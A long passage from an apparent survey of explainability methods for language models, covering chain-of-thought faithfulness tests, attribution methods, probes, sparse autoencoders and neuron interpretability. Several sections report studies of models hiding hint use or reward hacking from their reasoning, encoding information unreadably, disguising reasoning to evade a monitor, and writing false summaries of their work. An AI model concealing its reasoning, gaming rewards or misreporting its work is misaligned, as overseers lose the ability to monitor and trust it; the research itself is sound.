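| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | Young | 89.9% |

Newer models can do better than the 2025 results suggested, but their results vary widely. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a longer explanation should not be taken as a more faithful one.

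Young's experiment took 41,832 runs, with each model answering 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those with a hint. The acknowledgement rate covers only these cases and depends heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer in 35.5 per cent of cases, and hints that gave a user's opinion in 53.9 per cent. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. An average over several kinds of hint therefore partly reflects which kinds the researchers chose.

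Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is another source of error. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

Many reasoning models write a long thinking part, which users may not see, and then a short answer text. Young found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking parts but only 28.6 per cent of the answer texts, and interprets the gap as suppression. The 87.5 per cent may be too high, because a keyword count would also include thinking parts that mention the hint only to reject it. Even so, someone who reads only the answer text clearly gets the poorer explanation.

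If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer, it has left out a real cause. The researcher knows the hint was a cause because nothing else was changed. If the reasoning does mention the hint, it is accurate about that one influence but may still be incomplete, since the researcher planted only the hint and doesn't know what else influenced the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

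Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then had the model answer from the altered text.

A model might be asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and travels for 95 minutes. It might write that 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and that 35 minutes later it is 16:25. A researcher can delete everything after "15:50" and ask for the answer. If the model still answers 16:25, it didn't need to write the last step. The researcher can also change the time in the last step to 16:15. If the model then answers 16:15, it is using the written steps to reach its answer.

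The same model's answers depended on its written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On three sets of fairly simple science questions, having the complete reasoning instead of none changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. On algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time.

If the answer stays the same wherever the reasoning is cut short, it was probably settled before the model wrote the reasoning. An answer that stays the same after a mistake is inserted is weaker evidence of this, because the model may have used the reasoning and corrected the mistake without saying so. Inserting a mistake also makes the input off-distribution, since the model would rarely have written that text itself.

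If cutting or corrupting a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the reasoning has a causal role, but not necessarily the one readers assume. Young cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that language models can encode information in the wording of their reasoning in a way people can't read. If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning makes the answers worse, the model was relying on something other than the meaning.

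### Removing a fact from the weights

The text a model writes may accurately describe how it reached its answer, even if altering the text doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model is asked whether Lyon is in a country that uses the euro. It writes that Lyon is in France and that France uses the euro, and then answers "yes". If someone deletes these sentences, the model will still answer "yes", because both facts are stored in its weights. The network may well have combined these same two facts without needing to write them down.

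Tutek and colleagues (2025) altered the model's weights rather than the text of its reasoning. They split the reasoning into steps, trained the model until it no longer treated one chosen step as likely, and asked the question again. If this training changes the answer when applied to a step such as "Lyon is in France", the knowledge behind that step supported the original answer. In tests on four language models, targeting a key step often changed the answer, and the reasoning that the models wrote afterwards tended to support the new one.

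This test can show that a step was faithful even when the model didn't need to write it. Its weakness is that nobody can delete a single fact cleanly. If the answer changes, the training may have damaged something else, so the researchers also have to check that the model still answers unrelated questions as before. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have kept the fact in another form.

### Explanations that contradict each other

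Unlike the two tests above, checking for contradictions requires only a model's explanations, not its weights or the reasoning before its answer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that writes "There is a dog in the image" for one question and "There is no dog in the image" for another question about the same image.

The thesis describes a way to search for such pairs. The method takes an explanation the model has written, constructs a statement that contradicts it, and looks for an input that makes the model write exactly that statement. For e-SNLI, the search keeps the premise fixed and varies the hypothesis. It found a significant number of contradictions in the explanations of a neural network that performed well on e-SNLI.

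Contradictory explanations show that something is wrong, but not whether the explanations misdescribe how the model reached its answers or correctly describe a model that reasons inconsistently. Consistent explanations are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could explain every "neutral" label with the same general remark and never contradict itself.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

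A simulatability test compares how well a person or another model can predict the output with and without the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the input and the explanation − accuracy with the input only

For written explanations this is easily misleading, because the text can give away the answer. Anyone who reads "running does not imply going to the vet" can predict the label "neutral" without understanding anything about the model. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues separate the explanations that give away the label from those that don't, calculate the gain for each group, and average the two. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions:

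| Explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that give away the label | 56 | 76 | +25 points |
| 20 that do not | 13 | 12 | −5 points |
| All 100 | 69 | 88 | +19 points |

The plain gain of 19 points suggests that the explanations are useful. The adjusted gain is 10 points, the average of +25 and −5, and the second row shows that the explanations didn't help when they didn't reveal the label.

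Another way to avoid the problem is to have people predict the model's answer to a different question. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation misled the reader. The language models tested often failed this test, and explanations that people found more convincing didn't lead to better predictions.

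A similar question would work for the toy black box. If the explanation for "not good" is that "not" reverses the following word, a reader will expect "not bad" to be positive. A model that has only memorised "not good" as a negative phrase may not classify it that way. If such predictions keep coming true, the explanation describes a regularity in the model's behaviour, although the network may produce that behaviour in a different way. The explanation may be false or too vague to support a conclusion if the predictions fail.

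### A penalty on the reasoning at Google

The tests so far check whether a finished model's explanations are faithful, but training can also make them less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. In reward hacking, a model earns a good grade without properly doing the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the program that checks its work.

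A model can avoid a penalty of this kind in two ways. It can stop taking shortcuts, or it can take them without writing about them, and the penalty rewards both equally. To estimate which effect was stronger, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that wasn't part of any product:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequency of wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
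| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts at the end.

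Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, since that visibility had caused the problem. The amount of text about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the decline, although both were small runs at one company. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

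Chen and colleagues had seen a related effect when they trained models, without any penalty on the reasoning, in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't teach a model to report its shortcuts, although it avoids teaching the model to hide them.

Like Google, Anthropic has had this kind of accident, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases. It warns that later models could partly inherit the concealment if their training starts with reasoning from an affected model. Anyone who relies on chain of thought as an explanation therefore has to know how the developer trained the model and perhaps its predecessors. Some researchers instead train models to report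 measured facts about themselves.

### Whether chain of thought is an explanation at all

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that people shouldn't treat chain of thought as an explanation without further evidence. They cite results like those above, where the reasoning omits a bias or corrects an error without mentioning it. They expect such failures because a transformer carries out many calculations in parallel, spread across its layers, while a text presents one step after another. A few paragraphs can't contain everything that contributed to an answer, so the model may write a single argument when several processes produced the answer.

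Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, replied the same year in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. The usual hints are so simple that a model can follow them without any written reasoning, so the team replaced them with clues that were hard to decode. The written reasoning then nearly always showed the model using the clue. On this view, the hint tests mostly measure cases where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning, while people who monitor models worry more about complicated plans that a model can't carry out without writing them down.

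Another experiment that METR (2025) describes supports the reply. A model had to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning appear to be about a different science, and a second model tried to detect the real subject. On questions this hard, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not escape detection without getting considerably more answers wrong.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text is faithful, while the METR researchers ask whether a reader could use it to detect a particular behaviour. Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful for that. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, while it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could reveal reward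 hacking far better than watching only actions and outputs, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two. This method did not depend on the reasoning being complete, but incomplete reasoning is not enough for a judge who needs to know why a program reached a verdict.

The reply also depends on which tasks a model can do without writing, and that can change as models improve. Results from 2026 are discouraging. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A model with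 that ability may be able to disguise reasoning that older models had to write openly.

A model can also mislead people with no sign of it in the reasoning and no evidence of disguise. *Why do models task game* examines, mainly in DeepSeek v4 Pro, how models misreport the work they have done. Often the reasoning contains no plan to deceive, and typically it is just a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. Writing a false summary takes no more steps than writing a true one, so the model doesn't need to reason in text. Reading the chain of thought doesn't help here, so a user has to compare the summary with the work itself.

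## How explanations are computed after the fact

Post hoc methods explain a model by changing its input, inspecting its internal numbers or going back to its training data, rather than by relying on what it writes about itself. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives practical reasons for using them. These methods can't lower a model's performance, because they leave the model unchanged, and they can explain, for example in legal proceedings, a mistake that has already caused harm.

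The survey's illustrations include a film review that reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The classifier gives the correct label, "negative", a probability of only 0.18. A developer might want to know which words misled it, what edit would change the verdict, or which training examples taught it the mistake. Each question needs a different method and different access to the model:

| Method | Access needed | What it returns |
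|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME | Inputs and outputs | One score per word |
| Gradients, integrated gradients | The weights, for a backward pass | One score per word |
| Counterfactual texts | Inputs and outputs, and usually a second language model | An edited text with a different label |
| Influential examples | The weights and the training data, sometimes also saved checkpoints | A ranking of training examples |
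| Probes | Internal vectors and labelled examples | How well a property can be predicted from the vectors |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal vectors for a large collection of texts | A list of active features, which someone still has to name |

### Deleting words and adding them back

The simplest attributions come from leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

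Here f is the output to be explained, which for the toy black box is the probability of "positive". For "not good", f is 0.1. Deleting "not" leaves "good", for which f is 0.9, so the score of "not" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Deleting "good" leaves "not", for which f is 0.4, so the score of "good" is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The negative score for "good" is surprising but correct, because the black box rates "not good" lower than "not" alone.

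Leave-one-out fails when words duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains "superb", "wonderful" or both. Deleting either word from a review with both leaves the probability at 0.9, so each word scores 0, even though together they raised it from 0.5.

Shapley values avoid this by starting from the empty text and adding the words back. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method records how much each word changes the output when it is added, then averages over every possible order of adding the words. Each word keeps its place in the sentence. "Not good" has only two orders:

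| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" added first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good" added first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two methods therefore disagree on whether "good" counts for or against a positive verdict. For a text with n words, the general formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

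The sum covers every set S of the other words, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Shapley values always add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one, here 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The leave-one-out scores add up to −1.1, which doesn't correspond to any change in the output. "Superb" and "wonderful" would get 0.2 each.

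However, calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation. A twenty-word review has 2^20 versions, or more than a million, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of them. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, use LIME as their example of a typical post hoc method. For text, it works like this:

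1. Delete random words from the input to make many incomplete versions z.
2. Run the classifier on each version to get f(z).
3. Give each version a weight π(z), which is larger the more the version resembles the full text.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model g(z) = a + Σ b(i) × z(i), where z(i) is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it isn't. The fit minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².
5. Report the words with the largest b(i), whether positive or negative.

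"Not good" has only four versions. If they all have the same weight, the best surrogate is:

g = 0.675 − 0.45 × (is "not" there?) + 0.05 × (is "good" there?)

The linear model predicts 0.275 for "not good", while the black box gives 0.1. Because the linear model can only add up word weights, it is also off by 0.175 on each of the other three versions of the text. Its coefficients equal the Shapley values here, but this generally holds only for texts of one or two words.

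LIME normally gives more weight to versions close to the full text. With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, the coefficients become −0.66 for "not" and −0.16 for "good", and the surrogate predicts 0.147. The coefficient for "good" has changed sign because of the weights, which the user chose. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores.

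### Following the slope

Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate attributions without deleting words. A backward pass gives the gradient, or slope, for each word's vector e(i). A common way to turn this into one number per word is to multiply the gradient by the vector:

score(i) = e(i) · ∂f/∂e(i)

One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every word, so the method is much cheaper than deletion for long texts.

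The toy black box accepts only whole words, so a gradient needs values in between. Let a and b be the strengths of "not" and "good", from 0 for absent to 1 for present. This formula matches all four of the black box's values:

f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab

At a = b = 1, the slope is −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for "good". These slopes equal the leave-one-out scores because the formula is a straight line in each word taken separately. In real networks, the output follows a curve as each word varies, so the two methods usually give different scores.

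The curve causes a problem when a classifier is very confident. If the sum in a sigmoid classifier is 6, the probability is 0.998 and the slope only about 0.002. Every word then gets a score near zero, although the words are the reason for the confidence. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solve this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the real input:

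score(i) = (e(i) − baseline(i)) · average of ∂f/∂e(i) along the path

In the toy example, both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. The average slope is −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good". Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The user has to choose the baseline, such as a vector of zeros. The points along the path are vectors that don't correspond to any word.

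### Why the methods disagree

Every score in this table is a correct calculation for the same text and the same model:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.80 | −0.30 | How does the output change if someone removes the word? |
| Gradient times input | −0.80 | −0.30 | How does the output respond to a slightly stronger or weaker word? |
| Shapley values | −0.45 | +0.05 | How much does the word add on average, whichever words came before it? |
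| Integrated gradients | −0.45 | +0.05 | How much does the word add as all the words appear gradually? |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.45 | +0.05 | Which word weights best imitate the model on all versions of the text? |
| LIME, more weight on similar texts | −0.66 | −0.16 | Which word weights best imitate it on versions close to the full text? |

An author deciding whether to cut the word "good" needs the leave-one-out score. Shapley values are better suited to dividing the whole change from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two words. A user who sees only coloured words can't tell whether the colours show the effect of removing each word or each word's share of the total change.

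None of the methods reports the most important fact about this model, which is that "not" reverses "good". That requires a score for the pair:

f("not good") − f("not") − f("good") + f(empty text) = 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7

A text of 500 words has 124,750 such pairs, and some reversals involve more than two words.

### The smallest edit that changes the answer

A counterfactual text is the input edited as little as possible to get a different label. For "not good", deleting "not" changes the label to "positive". Deleting "good" leaves "not", which is still labeled negative, with a probability of 0.6. The counterfactual therefore identifies only "not", although leave-one-out gives both words negative scores.

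For longer texts, a program can blank out the words with the highest attributions and have a second language model fill the gaps. If the classifier's label changes, the program tries again with fewer gaps and keeps the shortest edit that works. For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", deleting "handsome but" might correct the label. The developer would then know that the praise had outweighed "unfulfilling". The explanation is easy to understand because it is ordinary text, but other edits of the same length may also work, and the second model's biases influence which one the user sees.

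Madsen, Reddy and Chandar distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. A counterfactual is a text that the model treats as a valid opposite, while an adversarial example is meant to break the prediction. For instance, a spelling mistake that changes a review's classification from negative to positive reveals a weakness in the model, but it doesn't show what the model associates with a good review.

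### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

The most direct way to measure how much a training example affected a prediction is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients.

TracIn, the method that uses saved checkpoints, follows from how training works. A training step on an example z moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss on z. The same step also changes the loss on the text x that someone later wants explained. The reduction is approximately:

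η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on z, with one slope per weight. TracIn adds up this product over the checkpoints. For example, in a model with only two weights, x might have the slopes (2, −1). A training example with the slopes (1, 0) then has a product of 2, so training on it improved the prediction for x. Another with the slopes (−1, 1) has a product of −3, so training on it made the prediction worse.

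Influence functions estimate what would happen if training had finished without z:

change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each weight changes. For a model with 100 million weights, the table would have 10^16 entries, so programs have to approximate it.

Methods that identify influential training examples can reveal mistakes in the data that word scores can't. If the ten most influential examples for a wrong prediction are mislabeled sarcastic reviews, a developer knows to correct those labels. But outsiders rarely have the training data these methods need.

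### Looking for a property inside the model

A probe predicts a named property from a model's internal vectors. To find out where a classifier registers negation, a researcher collects sentences in which "good" is sometimes negated, runs the classifier on them and saves the vector h at "good" in every layer. For each layer, a small model then learns:

P(negated) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The researcher tests the probes on new sentences. If the probe for layer 1 is right 55 per cent of the time and the one for layer 5 is right 95 per cent of the time, information about negation probably reached the vector for "good" between those layers. But the classifier may not use that information to produce its output.

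Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists a 2025 project with Rakuten that used probes to detect personal data. The probes worked on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw vectors.

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels, much as the non-negative word vectors found patterns in Wikipedia. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector h from a short list of active features:

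a = max(0, W₁ h + b₁)

h′ = W₂ a + b₂

loss = |h − h′|² + λ × Σ a(j)

The list a has many more entries than h, but the last term pushes most of them to zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and names the feature. The original model never uses the list a, whereas a model with a concept bottleneck has to use concepts that were named beforehand.

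The rebuilt vector h′ is also inexact. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model's predictions become when a sparse autoencoder's output is put back into the model at a single layer. They usually became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on the features therefore left out much of what the model used, at least with the autoencoders of that time.

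### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because a model's individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In a transformer, a neuron computes a number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the vector passed between layers. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, two dimensions can hold three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When one concept is active with strength 1, the readings for the other two are each −0.5, and ignoring negative values removes this error.

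In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary changes to the architecture. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100 per cent.

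For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent weren't yet understood. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons whose job expands step by step. One began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

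Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in these experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. With a description, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy because a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, would rarely activate on a random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

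Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model raises the token "John" for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. To read such contributions, they used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to find the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also confirmed part of the older view, that facts are spread across neurons, because getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually took changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so it was still readable.

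Readable neurons don't necessarily make a model's predictions readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts is too long for a person to read, even if every part has a clear name. This result doesn't contradict Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, which concerns single neurons.

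Other researchers doubt how much has changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and argues that the vector passed between layers stores overlapping concepts but the neurons don't, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the vectors even if they aren't needed for the neurons.

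If Cammarata is right, explaining a model's internal states no longer requires a second network with its own errors. The descriptions would still be post hoc, since someone writes them after training, but they would refer to neurons that the model uses in its predictions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, though unlike those classifiers they need no labelled examples.

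### When the output is a long text

A classifier gives one output per text, so one list of word scores explains it. A language model makes a new prediction for every token. With a prompt x and an answer of m tokens y(1) to y(m), the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(answer | x) = P(y(1) | x) × P(y(2) | x, y(1)) × … × P(y(m) | x, y(1), …, y(m − 1))

The probability of each generated token has its own attribution scores, one for each token in the prompt and each token generated before it. A 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer therefore produce 119,900 scores.

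The tokens already written can hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose a user asks whether a review that says "not good" is favourable, and the model writes "No, the review is negative." Deleting "not" from the prompt might change the probabilities like this, if the rest of the answer stays fixed:

| Token in the answer | Probability with "not" | Probability without "not" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
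| "No" | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| "negative" | 0.95 | 0.93 | +0.02 |

The word "not" led to "No", and "No" made "negative" almost certain. The score of 0.02 leaves out this indirect effect, so it makes "not" look almost unrelated to "negative". A researcher could include the effect by deleting "not" and letting the model write a new answer. But the new answer may have a different length and wording, so the two can't be compared token by token.

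A program can give each prompt word a single score by adding up the changes in the log probability of each answer token. In the example, "not" gets ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.50 from "No" and only 0.02 from "negative". In a long answer, the total also includes many tokens that nobody wants explained, such as commas and articles. Selecting one important token and explaining why the model gave it a higher probability than a particular alternative is often more useful. For example, a user could ask why "fish" was more likely than "memories" after "and thanks for all the", and calculate attributions for the difference between their logits. Words that raise both logits by the same amount then get a score of zero.

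### Who uses these methods

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists, most from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. All of them used SHAP or LIME. Eight named SHAP-based methods, seven named LIME and six named gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. One also used decision trees to classify text. Their tasks included detecting hate speech, matching résumés to jobs and explaining why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. These are mostly classification tasks, for which SHAP and LIME are best suited.

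Their most common motive was to justify a model's decisions to users and clients, some of whom were afraid to rely on a black box. Others wanted to find errors in their models. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven of the 15, including projects in finance and medicine.

Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that the methods they used, though common, were not sufficient for their goals. They complained about slow calculations, poorly maintained software, and the difficulty of judging whether an explanation is good and of comparing results from different methods. They considered the usual methods infeasible for large language models and wanted tools that also cover text generation. With so few interviews, these results are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

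Interpreto is a free Python library for this group. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the French research institute that led the project, it combines attribution methods with concept-based methods and includes metrics for explanation quality. It works directly with models from Hugging Face, a large online collection. Renault and Thales were among the project's industrial partners.

AI developers also have reasons to examine models' internal states. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from trying to understand models completely to detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what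 it writes may reveal less.

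## How after-the-fact explanations are tested and proved

Specialists told Dhaini and colleagues that they found it hard to judge whether a post hoc explanation was good. Researchers have several ways to check, and some establish much more than others. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods or training runs give the same explanation | The explanation doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice | Whether it is correct |
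| Deleting the marked words changes the output | The model responds to the loss of those words | Whether it responds to the missing content or to the odd text |
| A model retrained without the marked words does worse | The words carry information about the label that the remaining text lacks | Whether the original model used that information |
| The method finds a cause that the researchers already know | The method works for that kind of cause in that model | Other causes and other models |
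| A solver proves that the marked words fix the label | No replacement of the other words within a stated range changes the label | Replacements outside the range, and how the model uses the words |

### Whether different methods agree

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain how a classifier built on the language model BERT processed one film review. Gradient length ranked "eastwood" as the most important word. Gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest score, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier reacts to people's names could find support for either answer.

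Krishna and colleagues (2022) studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One of their measures is:

top-k agreement = number of words that both methods rank in their top k / k

For the toy black box, every method ranks "not" first, so top-1 agreement is perfect even though the methods disagree about the sign of "good". To detect such disagreements, Krishna and colleagues also compared signs and order. The six methods they tested often disagreed on four datasets, including one of news texts. Data scientists choosing between conflicting explanations often relied on improvised rules of thumb.

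Explanation methods measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Their agreement proves even less, since two methods can share a weakness.

### Training again with another random seed

Training a neural network involves chance. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the network sees the training texts. For *Sensibilité des explications à l’aléa des grands modèles de langage*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news, using the same 8,000 press articles and changing only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent, and among the 100 most accurate models the differences were not statistically significant.

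Researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain text classifiers' predictions for two short news texts that the models classified in the same way. For the 100 most accurate models, the correlation between explanations was about 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. Two texts are a small sample, but Bogaert (2025), in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, concludes that the effect is systematic. The structure of the text and the difficulty of the task both influence its size.

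These explanations could all still be correct, because two models can reach the same verdict from different words, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. But the explanation of a single model isn't enough to claim that a word generally marks an article as news, because another seed might have produced a different word.

Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 readable features, such as first-person pronouns and question marks. Training always reaches the same solution, so the model's explanations never vary. Its accuracy was 88.9 per cent, about seven percentage points below that of the best CamemBERT models.

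Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that better methods cannot remove this instability when features are strongly related. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" nearly always occur together in reviews. One training run may give most of the weight to "superb" and another to "wonderful", with no difference in accuracy. A ranking of the two words must then reverse between runs to be faithful to each model, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to declare a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

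Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent and gives interchangeable features equal scores. The average is useful for studying what predicts the label, but less useful to a customer whom one model has turned down, because that model may not treat the features equally.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) test whether a method's explanations change when the model does. They compare explanations of a trained model with those of an untrained one, or of one trained on scrambled data. If the explanations look the same, they reflect the text and not the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes passing this test as a basic requirement, but a method can pass and still rank the wrong words first.

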